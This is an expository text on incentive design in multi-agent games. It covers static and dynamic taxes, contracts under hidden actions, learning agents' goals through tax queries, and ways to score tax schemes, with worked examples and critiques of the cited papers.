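Dynamic taxes are more powerful when every equilibrium must be good. Hyland and colleagues show this with a two-agent game. In the start state, agent 1 chooses a or b and agent 2 chooses c or d. Their choices lead to a good state or to one of two bad states, and they always return to the start in the next round at no cost.

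| Actions at the start | Next state | Cost to agent 1 | Cost to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and d | good | 2 | 0 |
| b and c | good | 0 | 2 |
| a and c | bad | 0 | 0 |
| b and d | bad | 2 | 2 |

Both agents have the same goal, to keep returning to the good state or to one particular bad state. The principal wants them never to enter a bad state.

No static tax can strongly implement this objective. Suppose that under some static tax the agents have an equilibrium that avoids the bad states. Now suppose they instead choose a and c in the first round, which leads to a bad state, and return to the start in the second. From the third round on, they follow the original plan as if the game had just begun.

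The detour doesn't change whether the agents meet their goals, which depends only on what happens again and again, and it doesn't change their average costs, no matter how high the tax on it is. If an agent could gain by departing from the new plan, it could also have gained by departing from the original one, which is impossible because the original was an equilibrium. So the new plan is also an equilibrium, and it includes a bad state. Therefore, any static tax that leaves a good equilibrium in place also leaves a bad one.

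A dynamic tax with three memory states solves the problem. It charges nothing while the agents alternate between the start state and the good state. The first time they choose a and c, or b and d, in the start state, it permanently switches to charging each agent 3 per round.

Under this tax, any plan that ever leads to a bad state costs each agent at least 3 per round on average. Given the other's strategy, either agent could do better by choosing the action that leads to the good state each time they are at the start. It would then reach its goal and pay at most 2 every second round, an average of at most 1 per round. So no plan that ever leads to a bad state is an equilibrium.

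A good equilibrium also exists. If agent 1 always chooses a and agent 2 always chooses d, agent 1 pays an average of 1 and agent 2 pays nothing. Agent 1 would like to avoid its cost, but choosing b would lead to a bad state and a permanent charge of 3. (Any permanent charge above 1 would be enough.)

Static taxes fail only if agents ignore every cost that eventually stops. Most people and companies care more about this year's costs than about costs in the distant future, so a large static tax on the two bad combinations would deter them. Under the dynamic tax, a single mistake triggers permanent charges. By then the principal's objective has already failed, so continuing to charge the agents achieves nothing, and the threat works only if they believe the principal will carry it out anyway.

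### Equilibria that survive every tax

Hyland's thesis also describes which individual equilibria no tax can remove. For static taxes, this depends on how often each combination of state and actions occurs in the long run. An equilibrium of the cost-free game remains an equilibrium under every static tax if no agent can change these frequencies without also changing whether it reaches its goal. An agent may miss its goal in such an equilibrium, whereas every player that has a choice reaches its goal in the hard equilibria of one-shot games.

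With dynamic taxes, the condition from the one-shot case applies again. An equilibrium is hard exactly when every agent reaches its goal and would miss it if it changed its strategy in any way that altered the run. An agent that can't reach its goal can be influenced by a tax machine that contains a copy of its strategy. The machine taxes the agent while its actions match the copy's and stops permanently at the first difference. Since the agent can't reach its goal anyway, it will act differently to end the tax.

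Even a dynamic tax can fail to remove an equilibrium that both agents like less than another. In another game from the thesis, two agents must alternate between two places, starting with either one, and they can move only if they act together. Both orders produce the same long-run frequencies, so a static tax always costs an agent the same under either. A dynamic tax can make one order more expensive, and both agents will then prefer the other. But an agent that tried to switch alone would miss its goal, so the expensive order remains an equilibrium, just as keeping left does for the two robots in a corridor.

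### Removing many equilibria at once

To strongly implement an objective, the principal has to remove all the bad equilibria together. Hyland and colleagues extend the elimination theorem for one-shot games to do this. As before, a change is safe if it doesn't make an agent that was reaching its goal miss it. The principal sees only actions, so it must charge the same for any two combinations of strategies that produce the same run.

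They prove that a dynamic tax can eliminate a finite set of strategy combinations exactly when the principal can choose a safe change by one agent from each combination so that no chain of chosen changes by a single agent leads back to the run where it began. As in one-shot games, the principal then sets charges that fall with each step an agent takes along its chain. The tax machine follows the play until it has identified which of the listed runs, if any, the agents are on, and then charges the rate for that run forever.

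The machine needs only finite memory because the list is finite. Any two runs differ in some round, so after enough rounds the machine can tell all of them apart.

According to Hyland and colleagues, strong implementation is possible exactly when the objective is true in at least one equilibrium of the cost-free game and some dynamic tax eliminates all the equilibria in which it is false. These conditions are clearly necessary, but the proof that they are sufficient has a gap, because the set of bad equilibria is usually infinite. In the two-agent game, for instance, the agents could first enter a bad state in any odd-numbered round, and each choice of round gives a different equilibrium without the tax. According to a footnote in the 2023 paper, its elimination theorem doesn't cover infinite sets. The theorem does apply if there is a limit on how much the agents can remember, since they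 then have only finitely many strategies.

The thesis repairs one step of the argument. The paper had assumed that some tax removes the bad equilibria without also destroying the good ones. Hyland proves that if a tax can eliminate a finite set of runs, then some tax can do so while charging only those runs. But he then applies this result to all the bad equilibria and omits the footnote's warning that there may be infinitely many. His proof also adds the same amount to every cost, which preserves the differences between them, whereas the 2023 paper correctly raises all costs to the same level.

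The theorem may still be true without a limit on memory. In the two-agent game, a machine with three memory states removes infinitely many bad equilibria, because it only has to detect the first bad state, not the round in which it occurs.

#### No known upper bound

Strong implementation in these games is at least as hard as weak implementation, but nobody has shown how much harder it could be. Hyland and colleagues conjecture that strong implementation is not in 2EXPTIME, and Hyland's thesis still lists its exact complexity as open for both static and dynamic taxes.

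Agents with goals and average costs may need infinite memory to play an equilibrium. *Equilibria for Games with Combined Qualitative and Quantitative Objectives* (2020) avoids this problem by looking for equilibria in finite-memory strategies and building a small margin ε into the definition of equilibrium. Deciding whether such an equilibrium exists is 2EXPTIME-complete, but this result doesn't settle the question for ordinary equilibria. The tax itself might also need infinite memory, because the principal may have to consider infinitely many changes of strategy.

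Deciding whether an equilibrium exists can be harder when agents may choose at random. In *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games*, Ummels and Wojtczak (2011) prove that, for agents that care only about their average payoff, an algorithm can decide whether an equilibrium in pure strategies exists, but no algorithm can do so for randomized strategies.

### Two factories on a river

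Several other models of repeated play assume agents that weigh costs against gains. *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design (Full Version)* (Najib and Perelli, 2024) uses finite-state machines to give rewards to agents that maximize their average payoff. In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026), a planner announces incentives one season at a time and revises them after observing how the agents behaved in earlier seasons.

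*Incentive Design for Rational Agents* (Hyland, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2024) keeps the temporal formulas but gives them values between −1 and 1 instead of true and false. The value of "always x" is the lowest value x takes during the run, and the value of "eventually x" is the highest. An agent's utility is the value of its formula. A tax lowers the same number the agent wants to raise, so these are trade-off agents.

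Their example has two factories on a river and a village downstream. In every round, each factory either cleans its waste water, for a payoff of 0.2, or discharges it untreated, for a payoff of 0.4. If both discharge, pollution rises by one unit. If only one does, pollution stays the same, and if both clean, it falls by one unit unless the river is already clean. At k units, the river is ruined forever.

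Water quality is 1 − 2i/k, where i is the number of units of pollution. The village gets a payoff equal to the quality if it uses the river and 0 if it uses another source. Each factory wants its payoff minus tax to be high at all times, so it judges a run by its worst round. (The published model gives the starting state a payoff of 0, which would prevent any factory from ever scoring above 0. The calculations here start with the first move.)

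Without a tax, a factory that always discharges gets 0.4 in every round, whatever the other does. Cleaning even once would lower its worst payoff in any round to 0.2, so both factories always discharge. If k is 10, the quality drops from 1 to 0 in five rounds, after which the village is better off with its other source. After ten rounds the river is ruined. Even then the factories' payoffs don't change, so they never have a reason to stop.

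With a tax of t on discharging, a factory gets 0.4 − t in a round when it discharges and 0.2 when it cleans. It prefers cleaning if

0.4 − t < 0.2, so t > 0.2.

The regulator in the example can set taxes only in steps of 0.2. A tax of 0.2 leaves the factory indifferent, so the smallest tax that works reliably is 0.4. Under that tax, a factory that discharges gets 0. As in the Boolean games, the tax depends on what the agent saves, so the village's losses and the value of k don't affect it.

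The regulator wants the quality to stay at 1, which doesn't require both factories to clean, because one cleaning factory offsets one that discharges. Hyland, Mittelmann and colleagues therefore compare static taxes on one or both factories with a dynamic tax that applies to the factories in turn. The table shows what the factories get after tax if each discharges whenever it isn't taxed for doing so.

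| Tax of 0.4 on discharging | Factory 1, average | Factory 2, average | Factory 1, worst round | Factory 2, worst round | River |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | ruined after k rounds |
| factory 1 only | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | clean |
| both factories | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | clean |
| each factory in turn | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | clean |

If we look at average payoffs, they are right that taxing only one factory is unfair, that taxing both wastes profits, and that the alternating tax is both fair and efficient. But the factories in their example care only about the worst round, and by that measure the alternating tax is no better for them than taxing both all the time.

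If the factories did care about averages, the alternating tax would run into the problem from the two-agent game. Both factories could discharge in the first round, lowering the quality once, and behave well from then on without affecting their averages. To rule this out, the regulator would need a tax that depends in every later round on whether a violation has ever occurred.

The result of this example also depends on how "static" is defined. In the 2024 paper, a static tax may vary with the state, and the state records what the factories have just done, so the tax can apply only to discharging. Hyland's thesis uses the same example but defines a static tax as one that is the same in every state. Such a tax takes 0.4 from a factory whether it cleans or discharges, so discharging remains better by 0.2 and only a dynamic tax can save the river.

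### Checking a tax and finding one

Hyland, Mittelmann and colleagues study how to check whether a given tax works and how to compute one that does. The designer sets a threshold for its objective and asks whether the objective reaches it in some equilibrium, or in every equilibrium.

| Problem | Static taxes | Dynamic taxes |
|---|---|---|
| Check a given tax, for some or for every equilibrium | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
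| Find a tax that works in some equilibrium | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Find a tax that works in every equilibrium | 2EXPTIME-complete | in 3EXPTIME, and at least as hard as 2EXPTIME |

The proofs for dynamic taxes treat the designer as an extra player. They split each round into two, so that the designer picks the charges first and the agents then act. This requires a finite set of possible charges, so the model uses fixed increments such as 0.2.

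Finding a dynamic tax that works in every equilibrium means deciding whether there is a tax such that, for every combination of strategies, either the objective reaches the threshold or there is an agent that could gain by changing its strategy. This question switches twice, from "there is" to "for every" and back. The known algorithm takes 2EXPTIME for one switch, and the second adds another exponential. When the tax is given, the first "there is" disappears, leaving one switch. Static taxes avoid the extra exponential because there are few enough of them to try one by one.

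For n = 3, 2 to the power 2ⁿ is 256, and one more exponential gives 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. Hyland conjectures in his thesis that this extra exponential is unavoidable in the worst case. The steepest growth comes from the length of the formulas, not the number of states in the game, and the formulas are often short in practice.

These results give an upper bound for a problem that has none in the model with average costs. One reason is that the formulas can take the highest and lowest values over time but can't express a long-run average. The definition of success is also more lenient, because a tax that leaves the game with no equilibrium counts as working in every equilibrium, whereas strong implementation requires at least one. A designer can rule out such taxes by also checking that an equilibrium exists, which doesn't move the problem to a higher complexity class.

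### Agents that change their plans together

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone, but two factories might coordinate. An equilibrium is m-resilient if no group of up to m agents can make any of its members better off by changing strategies together. A 1-resilient equilibrium is therefore a Nash equilibrium. (The formula in the 2024 paper is wrong about which agents change their strategies, and Hyland's thesis corrects it.) All the complexity results in the table also hold for resilient equilibria.

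Coordination between agents can help the principal. In the corridor game, if two robots both keep left and each decides alone, a tax of 1 on keeping left won't make either switch. But keeping left is not 2-resilient under this tax, because the robots could switch together and save 1 each. If they can make such joint changes, the only equilibrium left under the tax is the one in which both keep right.

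Requiring an outcome to be stable against joint changes can also leave a game with no stable outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both prisoners to talk, and it is not 2-resilient because both would gain by staying silent together. A tax of more than 1 on talking makes silence 2-resilient. Each prisoner then gets −1, and no joint change gives either of them more.

The task is harder if the principal is the police and wants both prisoners to talk. Each prisoner gets −4 when both talk, so the police must tax silence by at least 3 to stop them from gaining by staying silent together. One prisoner could still stay silent so that the other goes free with 0. The silent prisoner would lose, but 2-resilience requires that no member of the group gain, even if another member loses. The police would therefore also have to tax a prisoner at least 4 for talking when the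 other is silent.

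## What if the designer cannot see every action or does not know the goals?

So far, the principal has seen everything the agents did and known what they wanted. Many principals cannot do both. An employer may know that a worker prefers an easy day but not see what the worker does. A marketplace may record every bid a trading program makes without knowing what the program's owner wants.

### Contracts that depend on what the principal sees

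Hyland and colleagues give the example of a manager who hires a cleaner but can rarely inspect the building. A cleaner who dislikes the work would clean only when an inspection is near. Economists call this problem moral hazard.

In *Principal-Agent Boolean Games*, they add it to the Boolean game with costs. The principal sees the values of only some variables, and the list of values it sees is an observation. A contract promises each player a payment of zero or more for every possible observation. If a player's cost is c and its payment for observation o is κ(o), its utility is

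u = 1 + c* + κ(o) − c, if it reaches its goal;

u = −κ* + κ(o) − c, if it does not.

Here c* is the player's largest possible cost and κ* the largest payment the contract offers it. As with taxes, goals still come first.

Contracts pay players, while earlier schemes charged them, but players make the same choices either way. Paying a cleaner 4 when the hall is clean gives the cleaner the same incentive as charging 4 when it is dirty. The difference matters a good deal to the principal, who pays, but the model does not include the principal's spending.

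### The store room that nobody inspects

Suppose a cleaner looks after a hall and a store room. Cleaning the hall takes 1 unit of effort and cleaning the store room takes 2. The cleaner wants only to save effort, which the model represents as a goal that every outcome satisfies. The manager wants both rooms clean.

A payment of 4 for two clean rooms is enough if the manager can see both rooms. If the manager can see only the hall, the closest contract pays 4 for a clean hall. The table shows the cleaner's payment minus the cost.

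| Rooms the cleaner cleans | Cost | Manager sees both rooms and pays 4 if both are clean | Manager sees only the hall and pays 4 if it is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| only the hall | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| only the store room | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the manager sees both rooms, the cleaner cleans both. When the manager sees only the hall, the cleaner skips the store room, and a different payment would not help. Cleaning the store room always costs 2 and never changes the observation, so it never changes the pay. Hiding one variable has made an achievable objective unachievable. (A developer who penalizes only the visible traces of an AI system's behavior faces the same difficulty.)

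Hyland proves exactly when a contract can make an outcome an equilibrium. The outcome must

- be an equilibrium of the cost-free game;
- give no player a way to lower its cost through a change that the principal can't see and that doesn't affect whether the player reaches its goal.

If the principal sees every action, only the first condition matters, because the principal can even out all the costs. It can't even out the costs of actions it doesn't see, so the game's own costs limit what the principal can achieve.

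An agent's own goals can help the principal. If the cleaner keeps lunch in the store room and wants that room clean above all else, the cleaner will clean it without a contract.

A real manager could also inspect the store room at random. The model doesn't include random inspections, which Hyland leaves for future work. If the manager inspects on one day in ten without warning, a charge of more than 20 for a dirty store room outweighs the daily saving of 2 for a cleaner who compares average costs. The charge stops working if the cleaner finds out the inspection schedule.

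### Reaching a hidden action through another player

Sometimes the principal can influence an action it doesn't see by paying another player. In an example from Hyland and colleagues, player 1 controls p, player 2 controls q, and both are satisfied with any outcome. The principal sees only p but wants q to be true.

| p | q | Cost to player 1 | Cost to player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 10 | 1 |
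| true | false | 10 | 2 |
| false | true | 1 | 2 |
| false | false | 1 | 1 |

Player 2 saves 1 by giving q the same value as p. Without a contract, player 1 sets p false to save 9, and player 2 then sets q false. If the principal pays player 1 more than 9 for setting p true, player 1 does so, and player 2 then sets q true.

If the principal could see q, it could achieve the objective by paying player 2 a little over 1. Because it cannot see q, it must pay about nine times as much, all of it to player 1. Hyland and colleagues point out that an employee can therefore profit from controlling what the employer sees.

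### Checking an objective without seeing it

Under this contract, the principal never sees q, but when it sees that p is true, it can infer that a rational player 2 has also made q true. Hyland and colleagues define two verification problems of this kind. Given an observation, the principal asks whether its objective is true in at least one equilibrium that fits the observation, or in every such equilibrium.

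Another game illustrates the difference. The principal sees p but not q, and wants q to be true. Player 1 always sets p false because that costs less. Player 2 then reaches its goal, and either value of q costs it the same. The game has two equilibria, one with q true and one with q false, so a principal that sees p is false knows only that its objective may be true.

If the principal observes that p is true, no equilibrium fits the observation. The objective then counts as true in every equilibrium that fits, but only because there are none. This should not reassure the principal, because the observation means that the players are not in equilibrium.

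The check for some equilibrium is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so like the check for every equilibrium it is hard even before the principal designs any contract.

### Removing bad equilibria with a partial view

Hiding a variable can also make a strongly implementable objective only weakly implementable. In a game adapted from one in Hyland's thesis, Player 1 controls *a* and *b* and wants at least one of them to be true. Player 2 controls *c* and wants it to be false unless *a* and *b* are both true. All actions are free, and the principal wants all three variables to be true.

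The cost-free game has four equilibria: one where only *a* is true, one where only *b* is true, one where only *a* and *b* are true, and one where all three variables are true. The principal wants the last. If it sees everything, it can pay player 1 a sum of 1 for each of *a* and *b* that is true, and pay player 2 a sum of 1 if *c* is true. Player 1 then sets *a* and *b* true, player 2 sets *c* true, and only the equilibrium the principal wants remains.

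Now suppose the principal can't see *b*. It would have to pay player 1 more for setting *a* false to remove the equilibrium where only *a* is true, and more for setting *a* true to remove the one where only *b* is true. It can't do both, and player 2 won't leave either outcome because it would then miss its goal. At least one bad equilibrium therefore survives every contract.

The lamp scheme for the two robots in a corridor fails in a similar way if the principal can't see the lamps. The scheme made the robots switch their lamps forever, and the principal can't pay them for switches it can't see.

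In general, a principal can eliminate a set of cost-free equilibria if it can choose a visible, safe change by one player from each of them. The changes chosen for any single player must not form a loop when outcomes that look the same to the principal are treated as one. The principal then pays the player more at each step in a chain of these changes.

Hyland and colleagues claim that this condition is also necessary, but that is true only if actions have no costs. For example, a cleaner might control only the store room. A clean store room is an equilibrium of the cost-free game, but because cleaning takes effort, it is not an equilibrium under any contract, so there is nothing to eliminate. The condition still fails, because the designer cannot see the only change the cleaner can make. The proof in the thesis wrongly treats an equilibrium of the cost-free game as an equilibrium of the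 game with costs.

#### The complexity of designing a contract

Weak implementation stays Σ₂ᵖ-complete with contracts. Hyland and colleagues prove that strong implementation by contract is at least as hard as any problem in Σ₃ᵖ. Wooldridge and colleagues had placed the tax version in a lower complexity class, but Hyland reports that they have confirmed this was an error.

Hyland and colleagues also state that strong implementation is no harder than Σ₃ᵖ, but their upper and lower bounds assume different descriptions of the game. The upper bound assumes a description that lists every player's cost for every outcome, which makes the description as long as the contract. The lower bound needs a short formula for the costs. The exact complexity for games written compactly therefore seems to be open.

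### Taxes as questions

A principal may instead see every action but not know what the agents want. The adaptive tolls on roads worked without that knowledge because they depended only on the harm that one more driver causes. But a principal with a logical objective needs to know the goals of agents that put goals first, because those goals determine which outcomes a tax can support.

Adiga, Kraus and colleagues (2020), in *Boolean Games*, show that the principal can learn the agents' goals by setting taxes and observing how the agents respond. The principal knows who controls each variable and which variables appear in each goal, but not the goal formulas themselves. Actions are free apart from the tax. In each round, the principal charges 1 for one value of every variable and nothing for the other. After the agents settle in an equilibrium, the principal sees all their choices and which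 agents reached their goals.

Suppose an agent controls *a* and *b*, and the principal wants to know whether "*a* true, *b* false" satisfies its goal. It leaves those two values untaxed and taxes the opposite ones. There are three possible responses:

- if the combination satisfies the goal, the agent chooses it, pays nothing and reaches its goal;
- if only other combinations satisfy the goal, the agent pays to choose one of them;
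- if no combination does, the agent chooses the untaxed one and misses its goal.

The principal gets its answer in every case. The method relies on agents that put their goals first, or at least value them above the total tax in the query.

A goal with 10 variables has 1,024 combinations of true and false values, and if the goal could be any formula, the principal may have to query each one. Goals with a simpler form take far fewer queries. For example, an agent might want at least k of its r variables to be true, where only k is unknown. The principal leaves "true" untaxed for half of the variables, checks whether that is enough, and repeats the test with a higher or lower number. With 14 variables there are 16 possibilities, from a goal that is always satisfied to one that never is, so four queries are enough.

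If the agent controls at least k of the variables, one query can be enough. The principal taxes every variable for being true, and the agent sets exactly k of them true because it won't pay more tax than its goal requires. Adiga and colleagues use this method when the principal sees the agents' choices but not whether they reached their goals.

If the agent sets none of its variables true, it may be unable to reach its threshold. The principal then has other agents set more and more of their variables true until this agent does the same. An agent that controls two variables and sets them true once two others are true must need four true variables. But without a report of success, the principal can't distinguish an agent that is always satisfied from one that never can be, because both choose the cheapest actions.

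### Questioning many agents at once

Queries to several agents can interfere with each other. Two players in Matching Pennies never settle under any tax, so the principal gets no answer. The two robots in the corridor might respond to every query by keeping left, so the principal would never learn that keeping right would also satisfy them.

Adiga and colleagues therefore also let the principal inhibit an agent. An inhibited agent can't reach its goal, so it chooses the untaxed values. If the principal inhibits one robot and taxes keeping left, that robot keeps right and the other does the same to avoid a crash. The principal then learns that both keeping right satisfies the second robot's goal.

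Adiga and colleagues concede that this much control seems unrealistic. In *Boolean Games*, the shorter version of the work, Adiga, Kraus and Ravi (2020) compare it to a charging system for electric cars that bars some cars from charging at certain times to avoid an overload. A principal with such powers may not need taxes to keep order, but it can still use them to find out what the agents want.

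#### Colouring the goal overlap graph

To decide which agents it can question together, the principal draws a goal overlap graph. Each agent is a point, and a line joins two agents if their goals share a variable. Adiga and colleagues prove that if no line joins any two of the agents the principal questions, and it inhibits all the others, then every query has at least one equilibrium, and the same agents reach their goals in all of that query's equilibria.

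This works because the agents being questioned can't affect each other's answers. One of them may control a variable that appears in another's goal, but that variable can't appear in its own goal, because then a line would join the two agents. The agent therefore chooses the untaxed value, as the principal intended. It doesn't matter which equilibrium the agents reach. This helps because even counting the equilibria can be extremely hard in a game with a single agent.

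The principal then colours the graph so that no line joins two points of the same colour, and questions all the agents of one colour together before moving to the next. Suppose 100 agents form a ring, each agent's goal shares one variable with each neighbour's goal, and questioning each agent takes four queries. Two alternating colours are enough, so the principal needs 8 queries instead of the 400 needed to question the agents one by one.

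In general, the number of queries is at most χ·q*, where χ is the smallest number of colours that works and q* is the most queries any single agent needs. For goals of the "at least k" type, q* grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables in the longest goal. Finding the smallest number of colours is NP-hard, but a simple method uses at most one more colour than the largest number of lines at any point. If every goal overlaps with every other, each agent needs its own colour and colouring saves no queries.

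Adiga and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated games with "at least k" goals. In games with 100 to 440 agents, each overlapping with at least 50 or at least 100 others, the number of queries rose with the number of agents when the principal questioned them one at a time, but depended on the number of colours when it used colouring. Colouring the graphs took 3 to 6 milliseconds on average. In games with up to 36,000 agents, computing time grew slowly with colouring and much faster without it, assuming 20 processors could work on each colour in parallel.

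The simulated agents in these experiments follow the model exactly, so the experiments test the method's efficiency but not its realism. Adiga and colleagues prove only upper bounds on the number of queries, so the minimum number needed is also unknown.

### Payments that tell agents apart

A principal that sees the agents only through unreliable sensors can't expect exact answers about them, but it may still be able to work out which of several known types an agent belongs to. To tell the types apart, it can offer payments that make them behave differently. These payments differ from the best ones for steering, because a payment that leads every type to do the same thing may serve the principal's objective perfectly while revealing little about an agent's type.

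Wei, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inference through Incentive Design in Markov Decision Processes*, use the example of two types of rescue robot on a grid. Both can head for either of two flags, one of which has fires around it. Entering a fire costs an armoured robot 0.1 and an unarmoured one 20. The principal can add a payment at the flag near the fires. When the payment is 1, both types go to the safe flag, and the principal can hardly tell them apart. When it is about 2.9, the armoured robot goes through the fire and the other still doesn't. (Wei and colleagues print this payment as 0.291, but their other figures imply 2.9.)

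The principal chooses its payments x to minimize

H(type | observations) + λ·h(x),

where h(x) is what the payments cost and λ is how much weight the principal gives to that cost. H is the entropy, which measures how uncertain the principal remains about the type after watching the agent. It is 0 if the principal is sure, and 1 if two types are equally likely. In the rescue example, the better payment lowers it from 0.79 to 0.15.

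To find good payments, Wei and colleagues assume that agents usually, but not always, choose the action with the highest long-term reward, and choose actions of nearly equal value about equally often. Behavior then changes smoothly as the payments change, so a computer can improve the payments in small steps. The resulting payments may be better than similar ones but not the best overall.

*Active Inference through Incentive Design in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes a larger test with five types of agent that differed in how they moved and what they wanted. The test used a random 10 × 10 grid, and the principal could offer payments in 20 of the squares.

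| | No payments | Best payments found |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy (at most 2.32 for five types) | 2.05 | 0.87 |
| Types identified correctly | 28.7% | 57.1% |

Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, so without payments the principal learned very little by watching. Payments doubled its accuracy, but it still misidentified more than two in five agents. It could probably have done better by spending more, since the method weighs accuracy against cost. But the principal knew all five types and their rewards in advance, and a real agent may not match any of them.

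### Agents that hide what they want

Like the adaptive tolls, these methods assume that agents respond only to current incentives. An agent that expects the principal to use its responses might act differently. In the "at least k" game, an agent that needs three true variables could set five true. It would pay 2 more in tax, but the principal would misjudge its goal from then on.

*The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) models a regulator that infers an agent's profile from the agent's past choices and pays the incentive it announced for that profile. The agent may act as if it had a different utility function.

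Suppose taking the train costs a commuter 3 in inconvenience. The regulator pays 4 to people it considers easy to persuade and 6 to everyone else. An honest commuter accepts 4 and gains 1 a day. Another commuter refuses 4 for five days, until the regulator raises the offer to 6. This commuter gives up 5 in total but then gains 3 a day, and after three more days is ahead of the honest one.

### Why not ask the agents?

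Endriss and colleagues begin their 2011 paper with the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, a well-known method from economics that gives agents an incentive to report their private preferences truthfully, for example in auctions of several goods. The designer asks all agents how much they value each outcome, picks the outcome with the highest total value, and charges each agent the amount by which its presence reduces the others' total value.

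Suppose three robot owners want the same charging slot, which is worth 10, 7 and 3 to them. If all report these values honestly, the first owner gets the slot and pays 7, because the second would otherwise have had it. The first owner gains nothing by lying, since reporting more than 10 would not change the price and reporting less than 7 would lose a slot worth 10 that costs only 7. The other two could win only by reporting more than 10, and would then pay 10 for a slot worth 7 or 3 to them, so they gain nothing by lying either.

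The charge resembles Pigou's, since each agent pays for the harm it does to the others. But the mechanism solves a different problem, because the designer assigns the slot, which a principal that only taxes actions can't do. The designer also aims to maximize total value rather than an objective of its own.

Taxing actions also requires agents that weigh costs against gains. If all three owners wanted the slot at any price, no charge would stop them from reporting whatever number might win.

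Even honest reports would not solve the problem of hidden actions. A cleaner who truthfully reports that the store room takes 2 units of effort will still leave it dirty if nobody checks. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) separates the problem of false reports from that of hidden actions in a model where an agent reports its private type and then takes an action that the designer may not see. The agent can understate its type but not overstate it. The designer must still tie rewards to observable results to influence the agent's action.

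## Which scheme should a designer choose, and when do payments or bans do better?

If one tax implements an objective, infinitely many others do too. For example, the principal can add the same amount to the tax on both values of a variable without changing any equilibrium. The principal therefore needs some other reason to prefer one scheme. It may also be able to pay agents or block an action instead of using taxes.

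### Four ways to score a tax

Wooldridge and colleagues propose four measures for an outcome of a taxed game:

- the number of players that reach their goals;
- the total tax the players pay;
- the largest gap between the taxes of any two players;
- the largest such gap between players in like circumstances, meaning two that both reach their goals or two that both miss them.

The first should be high and the others low. Economists call the idea behind the last one horizontal equity. If two players reach their goals and pay 5 each, while two others miss theirs and pay 1 each, the largest gap in payments is 4, but the gap between players in like circumstances is 0.

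A taxed game can have several equilibria, so Wooldridge and colleagues score each scheme by its worst equilibrium. The best scheme is the one that scores best among those that weakly implement the objective. Weak implementation requires the objective to hold in only one equilibrium, so the score may come from an equilibrium in which the objective is false.

In this model, a pointless tax can raise the players' utilities, which is a reason not to add them up, although doing so is more usual in economics. In the game where player 2 wants "q or r", the tax of 1,000 on both routes raised player 2's utility from 11 to 1,011, even though player 2 acted as before and paid 1,000 more.

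The tax measures have problems too. They ignore costs, so the tax of 11 on setting r true gets a perfect score even though it makes player 2 spend 10 on q. A principal can also close the gap between two players' taxes by charging the one that pays less a fixed sum whatever it does, which leaves that player worse off without changing anyone's behavior.

### Low taxes or many goals

Wooldridge and colleagues say it is easy to construct examples where the lowest total tax leads to a poor result by the first measure, but they don't give one. Constructing one takes some care, because the principal can always leave its target outcome untaxed. The two measures can conflict if the tax that removes a bad equilibrium also falls on an action that players need in a good one.

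Suppose two robots meet in a corridor, and the first has a lamp. A pedestrian, who controls nothing, wants both robots to keep right. All actions are free. The robots' goals are as follows:

- the first robot wants to be on the same side as the second, and must not have its lamp on while it keeps right;
- the second robot wants to be on the same side as the first if the lamp is off, and on the right if the lamp is on.

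The principal wants the robots on the same side. Only two of the eight outcomes can be equilibria, because in each of the other six, a robot that misses its goal could reach it by changing only its own action.

| Outcome | Goals met | With no tax | With a tax of 1 on having the lamp off |
|---|---|---|---|
| both left, lamp off | 2 of 3 | equilibrium, nobody pays | not an equilibrium |
| both right, lamp off | 3 of 3 | equilibrium, nobody pays | equilibrium, the first robot pays 1 |

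With the tax, the first robot would leave the bad equilibrium by switching on its lamp to save 1. The second robot then has to keep right, and the first has to follow it and switch the lamp off again, so the first robot pays the tax.

The principal can't avoid this payment. Switching on the lamp is the only change in the bad equilibrium that doesn't make a robot miss its goal, so the principal has to tax having the lamp off more than having it on. But the first robot needs the lamp off in the good equilibrium, so it pays the higher tax there. A principal that minimizes total tax will therefore impose no tax and risk the outcome the pedestrian dislikes, even though a tax of 0.01 would prevent it. Imposing no tax also scores better on both gap measures. It seems more sensible to count goals first and use the tax measures to break ties.

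### Searching for a tax

Levit, Grinshpoun and colleagues (2013), in *Taxation Search in Boolean Games*, developed an algorithm that looks for the smallest tax that gives a game an equilibrium. They measure a tax's size by adding up all the charges in the scheme, whether or not anybody pays them, and a low total means that the principal intervenes little. The schemes they look for tax only the values that players don't choose in the target equilibrium, so nobody pays there.

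The test games have a traffic light at every crossing of a grid. Each light favors either north–south or east–west traffic. Its goal is to match its two neighbors along the direction it favors, so that cars meet a few green lights in a row. The cost of favoring one direction is the number of cars waiting in the other.

For a given outcome, the algorithm first checks that no light that misses its goal could reach it by changing only its own direction. It then works out the tax for each light. If a light's choice doesn't affect its goal, and its current direction costs 30 while the other costs 20, a tax of 10 on the other direction makes them equal, and the principal would need slightly more to break the tie. If a light would lose its goal by switching, it needs no tax.

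The algorithm sets the lights one at a time and keeps a running total of the tax. Once the total reaches that of the best complete solution so far, it abandons the current branch, so it doesn't have to try every combination. The table compares the average number of checks with a rough count of the steps needed to try every outcome. The units aren't quite the same, but the gap between the two counts is very large.

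| Grid | Lights | Checks by the algorithm | Steps to try every outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 9 | 550 | 4,608 |
| 4 × 4 | 16 | 6,468 | about 1 million |
| 5 × 5 | 25 | 63,841 | about 839 million |
| 6 × 6 | 36 | 893,863 | about 2.5 trillion |

The computation still grows 10 to 14 times with each step in grid size, so this method would be impractical for a large city. In 100 random games for each setting, the total tax was about 4% of the total costs, whatever the grid size.

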